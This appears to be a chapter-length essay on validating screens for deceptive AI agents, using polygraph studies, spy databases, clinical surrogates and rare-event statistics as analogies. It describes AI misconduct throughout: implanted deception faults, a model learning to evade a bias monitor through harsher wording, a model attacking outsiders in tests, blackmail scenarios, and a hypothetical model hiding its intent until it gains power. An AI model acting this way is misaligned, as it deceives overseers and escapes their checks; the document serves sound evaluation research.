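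Misleading behavior can be a learned habit or an attempt to influence what someone believes. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, and would act differently if the opponent saw through the bluff. To tell the two kinds of behavior apart, an investigator can change what the other party seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously skeptical, it is probably following a habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog.

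Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from an honesty benchmark, in which it played a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach. Gemini falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice as a novelist would. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, though Gemini may have been writing fiction. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that they thought the instruction had changed its beliefs, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

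Smith and colleagues hoped that implanting faults would solve these problems, but concluded that it mostly doesn't. Ordinary training on demonstrations shapes what a model does but may not change what it believes. Training on invented documents can sometimes implant a belief, but researchers have to check whether it did, using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes this check harder. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than the model's statements, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the advice it gives.

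The objection matters less for the software company's specification, which counts a misleading report as deception whether or not the agent planned it, so an agent trained to misreport failed tests is a fair example. It matters much more if the company wants to know whether its screen would catch an agent that is trying to defeat it, because such an agent may adapt to being tested in a way that a trained habit doesn't. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can find out whether detectors work on strategic deception without clear examples of it, but they don't predict that detectors will fail.

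Researchers can make a fault more natural by creating the conditions for it and letting it develop. Developers train models to earn high scores, but a model may learn to earn them without doing what its developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a natural consequence of how developers train models and reports evidence that it spreads beyond particular tasks. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the first copy for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The first copy learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from disfavored countries more critically, though nobody had shown it how.

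This answers part of the objection. The researchers did not write the misconduct, so a tool can't succeed just by recognizing their examples. But it remains unclear whether the model planned to conceal its bias or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely. Researchers also lose some of the certainty that made implanted faults attractive, because they know what they rewarded but have to find out what the model learned.

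Models with documented misconduct are another source of natural faults. The software company could run its screen on Claude Mythos 5, which attacked outsiders during tests although nobody had trained it to do so. But the company would have few such models, and the designers of any new screen would already know about them.

### Mock crimes and the polygraph

Researchers who study lie detectors made this trade-off long before AI developers did. In a laboratory they can decide who is guilty, but in real cases they often rely on confessions to establish guilt, and the polygraph test itself helped to produce those confessions.

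The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *Test of a Mock Theft Scenario* (2001) describes a typical procedure. Sixteen people followed taped instructions to go to an office and ask the secretary for a Mr. Mitchell, who did not exist. They then waited out of sight until she left, took a ring from a cash box in her desk, hid it on their person, and prepared an excuse in case someone caught them. Another 16 people waited in the lobby. All 32 received $50 and were promised another $25 if they passed the polygraph test. Three examiners who didn't know who was guilty scored the charts.

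The examiners were right in 55 percent of their decisions, wrong in 23 percent, and undecided in the rest. An earlier study had reported 87 percent correct with a similar crime, and the institute had set a goal of 80 percent. The institute tried again with people who had first passed two questionnaires, one of them about the instructions, and accuracy rose to 66 percent. It concluded that its mock theft was not good enough to become a standard procedure.

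The mock crime may have been to blame for the low accuracy, since some participants might not have understood what to do or cared about the result. But low accuracy could also mean that the polygraph is a poor test, and a researcher who always blames the mock crime will never discover this. Suppose the polygraph is right about 70 percent of people in every scenario, and laboratories try many scenarios on 32 people each, keeping only those in which its accuracy reaches 80 percent. About one scenario in nine will pass by luck. Anyone who saw only the results from those scenarios would think the polygraph much more accurate than it is. AI researchers could make the same mistake by discarding every faulty model that their favorite tool misses.

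The National Research Council examined 194 polygraph studies in its 2003 review and found only 57 that met minimal standards and had usable figures. It compared them using an accuracy index, which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. A test no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The median was 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 for seven from real investigations.

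The two figures agree well, but the Council believed both were too high. Laboratory studies test people under clear, uniform conditions, often right after the event, with better examiners and equipment than are usual in practice. Field studies have different faults, such as examiners who already know the evidence. Polygraph examiners argued that laboratory studies make the test look worse than it is, because a participant risking $25 has little to fear. The Council found no good evidence for this and pointed out that innocent people may also be afraid when the stakes are high.

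The Council's main task was to judge whether government agencies should use the polygraph to screen employees for spies. Almost all the evidence came from tests that each concerned a single known event, such as the theft of a ring, where a mock thief knows exactly what he is lying about. But a screening examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information. The employee may not know whether a minor lapse counts, so two people who did the same thing may give different answers even if both try to be truthful.

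Four of the studies tried to simulate screening by following a mock crime with general questions. One had an accuracy index of 0.90, but when its examiners wrongly accused someone, they could look for an innocent explanation of the chart and remove that person from the study. The Council concluded about the studies of specific incidents that "generalization from them to uses for screening is not justified". It also concluded that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower.

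Even an index of 0.90 would not have been enough. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. If the agency relaxed the test so that only 39 loyal employees failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reports that supporters of the most common polygraph method still maintain that it is at least 90 percent accurate.

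The Council accepted laboratory evidence that the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident well above chance, at least in people who haven't learned to beat it. For screening job applicants, however, the Council wanted a plausible and tested theory of how past conduct, such as drug use, relates to future conduct of a different kind, such as spying, and it found none.

AI researchers have some advantages over polygraph researchers. They can train hundreds of models, test each one repeatedly and examine its internal activity. But the AuditBench investigator, like an examiner in a mock theft, knew there was something specific to find, whereas a developer screening a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault or what kind. Developers also need a tested theory of why a natural fault should show the same signs as an implanted one.

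### Designing a test with planted faults

Without such a theory, the software company should implant faults by several methods, including at least one in which the fault develops under training pressure. A screen that works with all of them is less likely to depend on the traces of one method. The company should train the honest versions as much as the deceptive ones, on material of similar length, and give some honest versions harmless odd habits.

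An outside team should choose the faults and keep them secret until the company has finalized its screen and recorded every score. The team should also confirm beforehand that each deceptive version misreports its work and can still do its job. If the company made these checks only after seeing the scores, it would be tempted to reject the versions its screen had missed.

Suppose the outside team implants four kinds of deception by three methods, making two versions of each, and trains 24 honest versions for comparison. The screen flags 18 of the 24 deceptive versions and 6 of the honest ones. In this invented result, each entry in the three middle columns is out of 2:

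| Fault | Invented documents | Demonstrations | Training pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports failed tests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| Tampers with logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Hides changes from reviewers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Leaves failures out of reports | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 6 |

The screen caught 75 percent of the faulty versions overall, but only 3 of the 8 (38 percent) whose fault developed under training pressure. That is not much higher than the 25 percent of honest versions it wrongly flagged. The company has some reason to trust the screen to find misreported tests, but very little reason to trust it to find omissions. Because each cell has only two versions, the company should make more versions with each fault before relying on this difference.

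The company should report these rates rather than a validity coefficient, because a coefficient depends on how many faulty versions the outside team chose to make. Here half of the versions are deceptive, and the correlation between deception and being flagged is .50. If only 2 percent were deceptive and the screen worked just as well, the correlation would be .16.

The 24 deceptive versions share only four faults, so they provide only four separate tests of whether the screen can find an unfamiliar fault. Even if the screen had caught all four every time, its detection rate for other faults of the same general kind could plausibly be as low as about 50 percent. To estimate that rate more precisely, the outside team would have to invent more faults.

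## Catastrophic conduct that has not been observed

Planted faults let the software company test its screen only on deceptions that somebody thought to plant. The developer of a powerful model worries most that the model will deliberately cause catastrophic harm, and no such act has been recorded. How reassuring that is depends on why. Such acts may be so rare that nobody has watched for long enough to see one. A model may have committed one and hidden it. Or no model may have had the opportunity yet.

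| Why the record is empty | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The act is rare | Many more observations, or a way to estimate very small probabilities | A closer look at the same few runs |
| The act is concealed | Checks that don't rely on the actor's own account | More observations by the method that missed it |
| There has been no opportunity | Evidence of what the actor would do if it had one | Any number of observations without one |

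Suppose the company has no record of the billing agent diverting a customer's payment. If diversion is rare, the company needs to watch more tasks. If the agent diverts payments and alters its logs, the company can find the diversions in the bank's statements but not by reading more logs. If the agent has never been able to send a payment, neither the logs nor the statements can show what it would do if it could.

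### The file of known spies

For decades, the US government has tried to screen its employees for espionage, which is rare and concealed. The Department of Defense set up its Defense Personnel and Security Research Center in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, who had spied on the Navy for 20 years. Throughout that time, a study of screening tests would have counted him as a loyal sailor, and following him for longer by the same means would not have corrected the error.

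The center keeps a database of known spies, which Herbig (2017) used in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* to describe 209 people. The database includes people who defected, died before trial or bargained for a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence against them, so it is less deficient than a list of convictions. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly other spies whom the government has not publicly identified or has not caught.

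The database covers the spies' jobs, clearances, motives and methods, and the crises in their lives before they began spying. Sixty-eight of the 209, or 33 percent, reportedly had trouble with debt. Nineteen had recently separated or divorced, and 44 showed unexplained affluence while spying. These figures can't establish whether flagging employees with debts would help identify spies, because they don't include how many employees who never spied also had debts.

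But the database has no matching figures for employees with the same access who did not spy. If 33 percent of them also had trouble with debt, debt would not help identify spies. If the figure were 50 percent, employees in debt would be less likely than others to be spies. If it were 10 percent, debt would be a weak warning sign. Among a million employees with 100 spies, a debt screen would then flag 33 spies and about 100,000 loyal people. Everyone in the database is a spy, so the criterion doesn't vary and a validity coefficient can't be calculated. The same is true for a list of AI catastrophes when no model has caused any of them.

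Herbig's figures on sex show how much a comparison group can change an estimate of risk. The database contains 191 men and 18 women, a ratio of more than ten to one. But Herbig reports that men hold four times as many of the government and military jobs that give access to secrets. Allowing for that, men were about 2.7 times as likely as women to become known spies. This estimate is rough, since the mix of employees changed over seven decades and some of the spies had no clearance.

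A better study would match each spy with several colleagues who had the same access at the same time, then compare their records. The records would have to predate the arrest, because afterwards journalists and investigators examine the spy's finances far more closely than the colleagues'. Most of Herbig's sources were published after the events.

Matching would supply the missing comparison, but it would still cover only spies who were caught. If investigators catch spies who buy new cars and miss those who hide the money, unexplained affluence will look more typical of spies than it is. Correcting this requires cases that were discovered for reasons unrelated to spending, such as a foreign defector handing over a list of names.

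### Surrogate criteria

When the event that matters is too rare or too distant to count, investigators often count something more frequent that they believe predicts it. Medical researchers do this regularly, since measuring blood pressure takes less time than waiting for deaths. Such a surrogate criterion can mislead even when it predicts the event well.

Patients who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppressed these beats would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs, which by March 1989 had suppressed the irregular beats in 75 percent of 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned those patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo, so treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison as measured by the surrogate,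 suppression of irregular beats.

Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Irregular heart rhythms caused two-thirds of the deaths. The drugs suppressed the minor irregularities that doctors could count, but they more than doubled the risk of dying.

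In the same year that the investigators stopped giving patients these drugs, Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this means that the surrogate has to account for the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment) = P(outcome, given the surrogate)

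If a count of irregular heartbeats is a valid surrogate for the risk of death, a doctor who knows a patient's count should not need to know which pill the patient took to estimate that risk. In the heart trial, knowing the pill would have changed the estimate a great deal. The drugs affected survival in a way that the count did not reflect, so it was a bad guide to treatment even though it predicted death well in untreated patients. For the same reason, researchers who have validated a surrogate for one drug can't assume that it holds for another drug that works differently.

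Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and match his definition exactly only when the outcomes are yes-or-no. Verifying them also takes data on the true outcome, which is a more basic obstacle for AI developers. Researchers could detect a bad surrogate in the heart trial because 89 people died in it. Nobody can run the equivalent check for AI catastrophes, so developers have to argue that a surrogate is sound without being able to show it.

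The condition still helps a developer see what could go wrong. Suppose training reduces the billing agent's rate of small lies from 5 percent to 1 percent. For small lies to be a sound surrogate, the retrained agent must be no more dangerous than an agent that lied 1 percent of the time before any retraining. That may be true if the training made the agent more honest, but if it taught the agent to avoid the lies that graders catch, the surrogate has improved without any change in the danger.

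### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the risk of such an accident. The rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, and 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years.

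A panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker reached the same conclusion about all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP relied mainly on injury rates to measure the safety of its processes, and took falling rates as a sign that it was managing the risk of explosions acceptably (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). BP also tracked some more relevant measures, but apparently didn't understand or accept what they indicated.

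Everyday injuries and explosions at a refinery have largely different causes. Harnesses and hard hats prevent falls and head injuries, but they don't prevent an explosion caused by a faulty gauge. BP had made its workers safer from everyday accidents, and its injury rate accurately reflected this, but the rate didn't measure the risk of an explosion. The regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and so paid less attention to plants where a disaster was possible.

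The unit's earlier incidents were a better surrogate. On the day of the explosion, operators restarting the unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. In earlier years, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most startups. Neither BP nor the previous owner investigated these events.

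The earlier releases involved some of the same steps as the one that later killed people. But an investigator who looks for warnings after an explosion will usually find some, and a list compiled this way has the same gap as the database of spies. It doesn't show how many refineries had similar releases and never exploded. A release is still stronger evidence than a spy's debts, because this kind of explosion can't happen without a release, whereas plenty of people spy without being in debt.

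### Which minor misconduct by AI models to count

By the same reasoning, a developer should look for minor misconduct that a catastrophe would also require. A model trying to do great harm would probably have to exceed its authority and keep its overseers from noticing, so hiding a code change from a reviewer or switching off a monitor is more relevant than rudeness or a wrong date. Claude Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders during hacking exercises resemble the releases from the stack, because the model knowingly put its task ahead of avoiding harm to strangers.

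This assumes that small and large misconduct have a common cause. The best evidence for that is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad material makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* reports scores for how models described themselves, averaged across all the dimensions it measured. The original models scored 0.04, those trained on bad code 0.38, and those trained on bad trivia 0.67. Self-descriptions are weaker evidence than behavior. Still, if training on a few thousand lines of careless code can shift a model's whole character, a model that cheats in small things may have a general fault.

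The effect is far from universal, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad content from that of any further training. Seven of the models it lists, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, showed no emergent misalignment. It also notes that the original research found misconduct in 20 percent of answers to its featured questions, compared with 6 percent of answers to the 48 questions chosen in advance.

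Misconduct also depends on the situation. In *Propensity Inference*, threats to a model and conflicts over its goals increased unsanctioned behavior, which agrees with what Lynch and colleagues found in their blackmail scenarios. A model might never cut corners in routine work and still act badly when somebody threatens to replace it. Counting its small routine faults would then reveal little about how it behaves under threat.

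Models with less minor misconduct could even be more likely to do something catastrophic. A model waiting for a chance to do something drastic would have good reason to behave perfectly until then, because developers might retrain it if they caught it telling small lies. It would then have a cleaner record than a careless but harmless model. Nobody has shown that a released model does this, but a developer who uses minor misconduct as a surrogate for catastrophic conduct is assuming that none does.

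Researchers can test part of the link between minor and catastrophic misconduct by checking whether models that hide small changes from reviewers are more likely to sabotage whole projects in staged scenarios. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that the link extends to catastrophes, but a weak one would be a good reason to stop using the small changes as a predictor.

### What zero cases can show

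An investigator with no cases can still put a limit on how common the conduct is, provided that there were real opportunities for it. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, independently of its other runs. The chance of seeing no misconduct in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

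Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero for a new kind of operation. It works well when *n* is above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths has shown only that the death rate is probably below about 3 percent.

By the same arithmetic, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 is still possible after 30,000 runs without misconduct. For a widely used model with a million comparable runs a day, that would be 100 cases a day. The developer would need 3 million clean runs to bring the bound down to one case a day, and about 1.1 billion to bring it down to one a year.

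The bound is the highest rate that the data leave plausible, and developers should not treat it as their best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. Suppose a developer tests one model 300 times and another 30,000 times and sees no misconduct in either. The bounds are 1 percent and 0.01 percent. If the developer uses them as estimates, it will conclude that the first model is 100 times as dangerous as the second, when the only known difference is that the first was tested fewer times.

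The alternative is to state in advance how likely each possible rate seems, then update those beliefs with the data. But when no cases have been observed, the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Statisticians have two common ways of representing near-total ignorance about a rate. After 30,000 runs with no cases, one gives an expected rate of about 1 in 30,000 and the other about 1 in 60,000. At a million runs a day, those rates would produce about 33 and 17 cases a day. "The Role of Informative Priors" therefore recommends using whatever is known, such as how similar models have behaved, and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

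O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies that the rule applies to independent events with a constant probability. Repeated runs of one scenario are often not independent. Blandfort and Pawar ran models 20 times in each of 24 versions of a test for acts such as blackmail. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved, so there was no variation to correlate with the models' predictions about themselves. Treating each model's 480 runs as independent puts the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior at 0.6 percent. But if a model always behaves the same way in a given version, there are only 24 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of similar versions in which it would misbehave is about 12 percent. The developer would learn more from new scenarios than from repeating the old ones.

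### Forecasting rare behavior

The 3/*n* rule treats all clean runs alike. A run in which the model came close to misbehaving counts the same as one in which misconduct was almost impossible. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that uses this difference. A language model picks its words partly at random, so even a prompt that it nearly always handles well may have a small probability of producing misconduct. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

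1. Draw a sample of prompts, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
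5. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and in one of them the line in step 4 is approximately straight. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75:

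| Worst prompt in | −log *p* | Probability of misconduct | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | About 1 in 50 | Forecast |

If the developer had taken one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would probably have seen no misconduct. The forecast is that among 100,000 prompts, one will produce misconduct about 2 percent of the time.

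Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from a small part of them, and compared the forecasts with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, and the large errors were mostly among very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

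Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, which are more relevant to a disposition screen. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. For questions on which no instructions in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, the average error was 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

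Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them.

To avoid taking so many samples, they altered the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, sampled answers from that, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the less safe version. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and the original was a thousandth as likely to give each of them. The estimated probability for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. On their benchmarks, this method matched brute-force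 estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a reliable judge of harm, and the less safe version has to misbehave in the same ways the original would.

Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability that it leads to harm by several orders of magnitude, so Angell and colleagues consider an estimate for one prompt a poor guide to the risk in deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates also varied substantially with the set of prompts.

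OpenAI's method avoids much of this problem by having an unreleased model continue real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that the method gave informative estimates of how often models would misbehave after release, even when the conversations came from public collections. But the method counts misconduct directly, so an act that occurs once in a million conversations usually won't appear in 100,000 simulated ones.

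### When the model gains new powers

Both the 3/*n* rule and the forecasts assume that the model will face the same kinds of situation in use as it did in the tests. Jones and colleagues increased the number of prompts by as much as a thousandfold, but did not study what happens when the kinds of prompt change. Giving a model new powers changes more than the prompts, because the model can then do things it could not do before.

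Suppose the billing agent has completed 30,000 tasks without diverting a payment, but could not send money during any of them. The *n* in the rule is the number of opportunities to divert a payment, which here is zero, so the data are compatible with any rate up to 100 percent. They don't show that the agent will divert fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 once the company authorizes it to send money. If 30 of the tasks had accidentally given the agent access to the company's bank account, the upper bound would be about 10 percent.

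Forecasting doesn't help either. Imagine two versions of the agent, one that would never divert a payment and one that would do so whenever it could get away with it. While neither can send money, both have a zero probability of diverting a payment on every prompt. The score in step 3 can't be calculated for a probability of zero, so there is no line to extend. Even if the company measured something else, such as signs of interest in the bank account, the second version might show none until it had access, in which case the two would produce identical data and no statistical method could tell them apart.

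The company could ask the agent what it would do with the power to send money, as Jones and colleagues did with their multiple-choice questions. The company would then be forecasting the agent's answers, and would need separate evidence that the agent's conduct matches them. The company could also let the agent send simulated payments, though the agent may realize that the money isn't real.

The company could also grant the real power gradually. It could limit the agent to payments of $20 and check every one against the bank's statements. After 3,000 payments with no diversions, it could say that the agent probably diverts fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments of that size. It would not know what the agent would do with $200,000, and an agent that was waiting for a larger sum would have passed. Each time the company raises the limit, it has to start counting again.

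## Combining imperfect criteria in one validation study

The software company can check its disposition screen against logs, AI graders, staged scenarios and versions with planted faults, but each has a known flaw. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the early 1950s, when they used tests of anxiety and other traits for which nobody could name a record or rating that everyone would accept as correct. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test developers should investigate before publishing a test, and Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper to explain the committee's least familiar recommendation.

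The committee distinguished four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both depend on a criterion. Content validity depends on whether the questions fairly sample an agreed subject, as in an arithmetic exam. Construct validity applies to tests of a quality, or construct, that has neither an adequate criterion nor an agreed subject to sample. An agent's tendency to deceive its overseers is one such construct.

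### Testing a network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl proposed dealing with the lack of a criterion by testing many predictions instead of one. The investigator writes down a theory of the construct, including what causes it, what it leads to and what it is unrelated to. They called this set of linked claims a nomological network, meaning a network of laws. If the test measures the construct, its scores should fit the network. No single prediction defines the construct, so a fault in any one criterion matters less.

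For the billing agent, the network might include four claims. Versions with bad scores should misreport failed tests more often than versions with good scores. Scores should get worse if the company rewards a version for misreporting during training. They should stay about the same if the company makes the agent's tone curt or has it work in a different programming language.

Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the theory. An investigator who is fond of the test can always pick one of the last two. If the screen fails to predict misreported tests, the company can blame the engineers who checked the logs, or decide that misreporting was never the sort of deception it had in mind. A network that loose is compatible with any result. Cronbach and Meehl accepted no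 claim of construct validity unless the network led to observations by explicit, public steps, but they set no pass mark. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that it is still unclear what a measure must do to count as having construct validity.

Part of the remedy is to make predictions that would probably fail if the test were worthless. Suppose the company tests 40 unrelated agents and predicts only that worse scores will go with more deception. A worthless screen has a 50 percent chance of passing. If the company instead predicts a correlation of at least .30, a worthless screen has about a 3 percent chance of passing, while a screen with a true correlation of .50 has a 93 percent chance. The first prediction is about twice as likely to succeed with the good screen as with the worthless one, and the second is about 30 times as likely. These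 ratios hold only if the company fixes the prediction beforehand and accepts a failure, because a success is no evidence if the company would have explained away any failure.

### Traits and methods

Trochim observes in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the nomological network was useful in theory but did not include a method. Campbell and Fiske tried to supply one in 1959. In their approach, the investigator measures at least two traits by at least two methods, then tabulates the correlations among all the measures.

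In this invented example, the company measures 200 unrelated agents, far more than it could really get, so that chance has little effect on the results. The traits are deceiving overseers and overreach (acting without authorization). The methods are a questionnaire that each agent answers about itself, staged scenarios, and an audit of logs from real work. High scores are bad on every measure.

| | Questionnaire: deception | Questionnaire: overreach | Scenarios: deception | Scenarios: overreach | Logs: deception | Logs: overreach |
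|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: deception | (.90) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire: overreach | .65 | (.90) | | | | |
| Scenarios: deception | .20 | .15 | (.75) | | | |
| Scenarios: overreach | .20 | .25 | .35 | (.70) | | |
| Logs: deception | .10 | .10 | **.50** | .15 | (.70) | |
| Logs: overreach | .10 | .15 | .20 | **.45** | .25 | (.65) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that these go along the diagonal in place of each measure's correlation with itself. They should be the highest values in the table.

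Different methods of measuring the same trait should produce correlated scores, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Scores from the scenarios and the logs correlate fairly well for deception (.50) and overreach (.45). Measures of different traits should correlate less, which is discriminant validity. Deception scores from the scenarios correlate only .35 with overreach scores from the same scenarios and .20 with overreach scores from the logs, so the scenarios seem to measure deception in particular.

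The questionnaire fails because it mostly measures how an agent answers questionnaires. Its deception score correlates .65 with its own overreach score but only .10 with deception in the logs. An investigator who had looked only at its reliability of .90 would have thought it the best of the three methods.

A high correlation between two traits can reflect a real link between them rather than a fault in the method. People who steal tend to misbehave in other ways too, and the same may be true of agents. A real link between deception and overreach should appear in the matrix under every method, including when one trait comes from the scenarios and the other from the logs. Those correlations are only .20 and .15, so a real link can explain little of the .65 correlation in the questionnaire.

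The methods must also have different faults. An AI grader shares most of its faults with another grader from the same developer, but hardly any with a bank statement.

Later researchers fitted statistical models that divide each score into a part due to the trait, a part due to the method, and random error. Marsh and colleagues report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) that the calculations often fail to reach a solution, that the models can leave traits and methods hard to tell apart, and that researchers disagree about which model to use. They propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's guidelines, but first using a measurement model to remove random error from the correlations. Most AI studies can test only a few dozen AI systems, so reading the plain matrix is probably safer for them.

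### When the reference standard is wrong

Medical researchers judge a new test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way to find out who has the disease. They report the new test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. But the reference standard is sometimes wrong too, as when a laboratory culture misses an infection.

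Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 of the billing agent's sessions, of which 1,000 (10 percent) are deceptive. Its true sensitivity is 80 percent and its true specificity is 90 percent, so it flags 800 deceptive sessions and 900 honest ones. The company doesn't know these figures and uses a review by engineers as its reference standard. The review has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, so the engineers flag 700 deceptive sessions and 450 honest ones, or 1,150 in all.

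If the monitor and the engineers make their mistakes independently, the monitor flags 80 percent of the 700 and 10 percent of the 450, which is 605 sessions. Its apparent sensitivity is 605 out of 1,150, or 53 percent. A good monitor therefore appears to miss nearly half of all deceptions, mainly because the engineers' 450 false alarms count as deceptions and the monitor flags only 45 of them.

The company can correct this if it knows the engineers' error rates, perhaps from seeded transcripts. Let *x* be the number of deceptive sessions among the 1,700 that the monitor flagged. The engineers should flag 70 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest:

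0.70*x* + 0.05(1,700 − *x*) = 605, so *x* = 800

The engineers' error rates also imply 1,000 deceptive sessions in all, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80 percent. But the equation assumes independent errors. Perhaps the monitor and the engineers are both suspicious of terse reports and both trust fluent ones. In every row below, each has the same true accuracy as before, and only the overlap between their mistakes changes:

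| Errors | Deceptive sessions both flag | Honest sessions both flag | Apparent sensitivity | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 560 | 45 | 53% | 80% |
| Slightly shared | 590 | 75 | 58% | 89% |
| Strongly shared | 665 | 360 | 89% | 145% |

Strongly shared errors push the apparent sensitivity above the true one. The corrected figure of 145 percent is impossible, so the company can at least tell that the errors are not independent. The middle row is more dangerous, because 89 percent looks reasonable and the company cannot tell from the data that it is wrong.

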